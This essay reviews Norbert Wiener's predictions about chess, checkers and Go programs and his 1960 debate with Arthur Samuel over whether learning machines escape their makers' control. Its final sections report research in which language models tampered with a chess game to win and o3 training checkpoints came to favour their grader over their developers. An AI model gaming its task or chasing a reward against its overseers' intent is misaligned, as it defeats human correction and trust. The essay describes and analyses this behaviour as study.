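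General language models are much weaker when they choose the moves themselves. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for them, which OpenAI's o3 won. Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated o3's rating at around 1200, below the average tournament player. That was more than a year ago, and models have improved a great deal since, so his estimate is better treated as a minimum for current models. A model that can run software can also have Stockfish choose its moves.

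### Checkers takes longer than Wiener expected

Wiener thought a better endgame might bring Samuel's checkers program close to master level. The program had won a famous game in 1962, when Samuel wanted a good game for an anthology. Its opponent was Robert Nealey, a blind player whom IBM presented as one of the best in the country.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the checkers program Chinook, reanalyzed the game with Chinook's help. According to his account in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. Nine moves later the program made a terrible mistake, which Samuel praised in his notes as a masterstroke. Nealey could then have drawn but missed the chance. He was not a master, and he did not win the Connecticut championship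 until 1966. In a six-game rematch by mail, he won one game and drew the other five.

Stronger players had little trouble beating the program. Samuel reported that the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail in 1965, though the program drew a hurried game across the board. The Pacific Coast champion beat it twice. Schaeffer describes a 1966 event where the program lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury. The two accounts differ, and it is unclear whether they concern the same games, but neither describes a program near master level.

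By then the program searched much more efficiently. Samuel calculated that if it considered moves in the ideal order, alpha-beta pruning would let it look ten plies ahead in about five minutes instead of more than 1,000 hours. The actual savings were smaller but still enormous. So lack of depth was not its only problem, and Wiener was wrong to think that the endgame was the only obstacle.

The publicity also did lasting damage, because many people came to believe that Samuel had solved checkers. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that the game would be completely decidable within ten years. Darrach wrote in 1970 that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players. According to the University of Alberta, researchers largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. As late as 1992, an official at a Canadian funding agency asked Schaeffer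 whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game.

Schaeffer's team began work on Chinook in 1989. The following year, Chinook finished second to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in the US national tournament. Checkers programs therefore reached a convincing master level several years after Belle won its title in chess, the opposite of the order Wiener expected. Checkers, though the simpler game, came later partly because so few people were working on it.

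Tinsley had lost only nine tournament games in about 40 years, according to *Chinook* (Propp 1997), an account of his 1994 match against the program in Boston. He had beaten Chinook in 1992. In 1994 they drew the first six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Chinook took the title without having beaten him in a match, and he died the next year.

In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game, storing the correct result for every position with ten pieces or fewer, and searched forwards from the opening until they reached those positions. The endgame had been the weak point of Samuel's program, as Wiener had said, but with these stored results computers can play it perfectly.

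### Go

After passing on his friends' opinion about chess, Wiener added his own judgement that Go would continue to challenge engineers. He gave no date, and the judgement held up for more than 50 years.

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four plies ahead involves nearly four billion lines of play, almost 5,000 times as many as in chess. Even a crude chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead from the value of the pieces, but Go has no similarly simple measure. In 2008, 11 years after Deep Blue's victory, a program made news by beating a professional Go player after starting with nine extra stones.

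DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1, and a later version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, as AlphaZero later did. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran on digital computers. Wollowski (2024) observes in *Alchemy and AI* that it evaluates positions by pattern recognition, one of the four areas in which Dreyfus had found artificial intelligence stagnating.

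### Whether people would keep playing

Wiener's friends thought that "the days of chess as an interesting human occupation" were numbered. He had some sympathy with their reasoning. He wrote that a game "loses all interest" once it has a complete theory, as noughts and crosses does. He added that the checkers machine might already have destroyed interest in checkers if the cut-and-dried play of human experts had not greatly reduced it first.

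The history of checkers supports his qualification. Propp writes that the game was most popular during the Depression and declined steadily afterwards, so the decline began long before any program was good at it. Experts drew most of their games, so tournament organisers began choosing the first three moves by lot from a list of 144 openings and having the players play each opening twice, once from each side. People still compete under rules like these, although researchers solved the game in 2007.

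The friends were plainly wrong about chess. Chess.com, the largest chess site, announced in 2025 that it had passed 200 million members. That number includes many inactive accounts, so games played are a better measure. Lichess, a free site that publishes its data, recorded roughly 90 million rated games a month in 2025. Professional chess is also doing well. The 2025 World Cup in Goa had 206 players and a prize fund of $2 million.

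The friends seem to have assumed that people play chess because nothing else plays it better. Most players were never close to being the best, so it mattered little to them that the best player was now a machine instead of a Soviet grandmaster. They mostly want an opponent of about their own strength, and chess sites find them one in seconds. Engines have also made the game easier to follow, since spectators can see who is winning without understanding why.

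The worry had more basis among top players. They now prepare their openings with engines, often far into the game, and in the 2018 world championship match Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 of their regular games. Some leading players have turned to a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes prepared openings useless. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019 at 36, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated."

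## Whether a machine that beats its programmer is out of control

In 1954 Wiener put the chess machine in a class of machines with "very sinister possibilities", partly because Shannon had suggested that it might lead to a machine for evaluating military situations. He thought then that the danger came mainly from the people who would use such machines. By 1960 he was arguing that a learning machine could escape its maker's full control, and his evidence was that Samuel's checkers program had beaten Samuel.

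### Dubarle's governing machine

A Dominican friar named Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on December 28, 1948, and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect data on matters such as production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and work out the most probable course of events and the most favourable decision. Dubarle treated politics as a game in von Neumann's sense, with the state as the best-informed player, able to offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

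Dubarle didn't expect the machine soon, because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change as people react to the results. His example was the Gallup Poll's experience in the 1948 US election. He thought the game would be stable enough to predict only if most of the players were ignorant and a skilled player exploited them, or if they had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a privileged few.

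Wiener quoted the review at length and took it seriously, but he did not fear that the machine would take over by itself, because he thought it too crude to show a thousandth part of a human being's "purposive independent behavior." He feared that a person or a group would use it to control everybody else, or that political leaders would govern by methods as narrow as a machine's without using one. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something similar with game theory.

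However, the same chapter already contained part of his later position. In it, he used two old stories to describe decision-making machines. A machine that can't learn is completely literal-minded, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's tale, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that learns is like the genie in the bottle, and "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay Wiener drafted for The New York Times in 1949, in which he had already warned that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked.

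He also wrote more reassuring things in those years. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a draft comment on a 1952 paper of Wiener's, quotes him as saying that machines had no independent will and endangered humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." So by 1960 it was mostly his emphasis that had changed. He could also now point to an actual machine that learned, which he couldn't do in 1954.

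### The argument of 1960

Wiener was attacking a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain under human control. He replied with an argument that has four steps:

1. A learning machine can come to beat the person who programmed it.
2. The programmer therefore did not foresee all of its strategy.
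3. Machines also act faster than people can follow.
4. People may therefore not know, until it is too late, that they should turn the machine off.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained more fully why he inferred from Samuel's losses to his own program that Samuel had not foreseen how it would play. He argued that Samuel should have had no difficulty in beating the program if he had foreseen all its new habits. That is right for a machine that makes mistakes, because anyone who could predict its every reply could look for a line of play that exploits those mistakes. It would not be right for a perfect player, because a person can know exactly how a perfect noughts-and-crosses machine will answer each move and still never beat it.

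Samuel's program was far from perfect, so his losses show that he could not predict its play, but not that he was ignorant of what its moves were meant to achieve. Someone playing Stockfish today cannot predict its next move but can be almost certain that it will win. A program can also beat its makers without learning. Deep Blue would have easily beaten the people who set most of its weights by hand.

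Wiener's claim about speed was about machines in general, not checkers. Samuel's program played slowly enough for Samuel to watch every move. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but they might do so only long after it had finished its task, as a driver may react only after the car has hit a wall.

Wiener argued that an off switch is of little use to people who don't know they have a reason to use it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. AlphaZero's training is a good modern example. The program played about 1,360 games a second, so nobody could have followed them, though anybody with access to the computers could have stopped them.

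In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they must be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." The factory example supports this conclusion better than his emphasis on speed does, because the machine isn't especially fast. The owner has months to intervene and lacks only the information that the bottles aren't selling.

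Wiener's comparison with slavery is weaker. He observed that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. A clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. But the slave had interests of his own before he met his master, and Samuel disputed that a machine could have interests of its own.

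### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in *Science* on September 16, 1960, in a letter whose title included the word "refutation". He agreed that machines could exceed their designers' abilities and be dangerous, and pointed out that both are true of cars. He also agreed that people should be careful about the purpose they give a machine. In his example, someone who wants the house at 70 degrees in the morning should not set the thermostat to 32, but once he has set it to 70, he need not worry that the furnace will develop a preference for 32.

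Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in an extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer." Samuel allowed that a program might change its own rules, or even that one machine might design a better one, but the machine would still need instructions for doing so, and adding more levels of instructions would never produce a will.

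This is a strong reply in the case of checkers. Samuel had chosen the program's goal and written the procedure by which it learned, so when it beat him, it did what he had built it to do. On this view, his defeat was a success for him as its programmer.

Samuel's conclusion is less convincing. He wrote that believing a machine could develop a will of its own meant believing either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many philosophers accept neither, since they think a will can be real even if it has mechanical causes. More importantly, Wiener's argument doesn't require the machine to have a will. His bottle factory has none, but it still ruins its owner, because its "subsidiary intention" to keep producing bottles follows correctly from the purpose the owner gave it.

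Wiener later addressed the objection that the designer had built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence. He accepted this "in one sense", but denied that the designer must therefore have explicitly foreseen what the machine would do. Samuel didn't change his mind, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man."

In his 1981 draft, Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified." He thought computers had done a great deal of good. This was a reasonable judgement of the machines that existed by then, and it counts against anyone who had expected an early disaster. But few of those machines learned anything, so they hardly tested a claim about learning machines. Samuel also criticised Wiener for assuming in 1952 that computers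 would always be severely limited, and listed the improvements in speed, complexity and cost that Wiener had not foreseen. Those improvements made Wiener's 1960 argument more relevant.

### What a lost game of checkers is evidence for

Wiener and Samuel were arguing about originality, purposes and correction at once. Here, a machine is original if it produces things its makers did not foresee. It has purposes of its own if it pursues aims they did not give it. It is correctable if they can notice when something goes wrong and then stop or change the machine. A machine can have any one of these properties without the others.

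The lost game is good evidence of originality. Samuel had supplied the list of features, but he had not worked out the weights or the moves that followed from them. Wiener thought this was enough to call the program original, and a recent mathematical result makes the case much stronger. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be reversed by another polynomial formula. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

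Nobody had put that counterexample into the machine, because nobody knew it. Samuel could reply that it follows from the rules of algebra and the way the developers trained the model. But a mathematician's discoveries follow from algebra and an education in the same sense, and the slogan that nothing comes out but what went in is no longer a reason to expect that people will know what a machine will produce. Wiener was right about originality. The result doesn't support the idea of machines with their own purposes, however, since finding such an example is just what a mathematician would want from the model.

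The checkers game isn't evidence that the program had purposes of its own either, since Samuel had made winning its goal. On this point Wiener ended up closer to Samuel than their quarrel suggests. In his 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that machines would start a war only "if we let them", and that if people failed through intellectual laziness to stay smarter than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination.

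Losing to his program did not reduce Samuel's ability to correct it. He could still stop it, rewrite it or change its weights. But the programming error in his second series of games is a small example of Wiener's worry. Samuel could have corrected the error at any moment, and presumably didn't because he had not noticed it. His failure to correct it had nothing to do with how well the program played.

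### When a task can be made into a game

Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a game-playing machine can do any job that has a "clear-cut, objective criterion of merit." Chess has one, because even an intelligent child can tell whether someone has won, though players may not know how to win. He put the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* at the other extreme. The balls are hedgehogs and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so winning has no meaning and nothing can learn to do it.

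Many useful tasks lie between these two, and machine translation was one of Wiener's examples. A good translation should give its readers the same impression that the original gives its readers, which is hard to measure. He therefore suggested a simpler test, in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and a second translates it back. The result should be recognisably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that copied the English unchanged, for example, would pass it. He thought the best hope was to have an expert human translator criticise and teach the machine.

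War worried Wiener most because it looks like a game. In 1960 he thought learning machines might well come to control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to teach the machines anything would probably leave humanity "already wiped out." The machines would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for victory did not match what a country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival.

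Suppose a war game awards one point for each enemy city destroyed and deducts nothing for friendly cities lost. A plan that destroys 20 enemy cities and loses 50 friendly ones scores 20, while a truce scores 0, so the machine recommends the war. If the designers deduct a point for each friendly city lost, the scores become −30 and 0, and the machine recommends the truce. This correction depends on the designers noticing the omission, and the new score still leaves out neutral countries, famine and anything else they forgot.

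A programmer who sees a chess machine pursuing the wrong goal can fix it and play again, but a nuclear war can't be replayed, and Wiener pointed out that nobody is an expert in it. He also suspected that the people designing the war games would be tempted to assume too little damage, because this made them look patriotic and kept generals and missile companies in business. "Failsafe" devices, which are meant to make a machine fail harmlessly, would help only against dangers that someone had already recognised. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that he wanted computers to provide information about what would happen if people pushed the button under many different circumstances, and about when not to push it.

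In 1954 Wiener described only machines that do not learn as literal-minded, and compared learning machines to a genie. By the time of *God and Golem, Inc.*, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. This makes his warning harder to refute, because Samuel's objection that a machine is not a genie no longer applies. A literal-minded machine, like the monkey's paw, can do harm without a will of its own if its instructions are badly worded.

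### Machines that pursue the score

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Some models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often did this without encouragement, while two other models did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

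This is the sort of nominal victory Wiener described, and it also bears out his 1954 warning that a chess machine that can learn needs the rules built in as constraints. An ordinary chess program cannot make an illegal move, because its code limits it to legal ones. The language models had learned the rules, but nothing forced them to follow those rules. Samuel could fairly say that the researchers set the aim of winning and that the tampering was only a means to it. But he had also said that such means follow from rules the programmer specifies, and nobody had written a rule telling these models to tamper. The experiment gives no evidence that people could no longer stop the models.

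In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's behaviour and training strengthens whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how a preference for the score can grow during training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it favoured. The later versions leaned more towards what the grader rewarded.

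This is a harder case for Samuel's argument than the chess experiment. The developers chose the training method, so the tendency does derive from something they put in, as he said it must. But a model that favours its grader over its developers is not carrying out their intentions. Training can produce a tendency that nobody chose, unlike Samuel's thermostat, which keeps to the temperature its owner sets.

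The result gives Wiener good but limited support. The researchers had planted the conflicting beliefs themselves, and the versions they tested lacked safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used. The researchers could also see the tendency growing by comparing copies from several stages of training, whereas Wiener most feared a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal.
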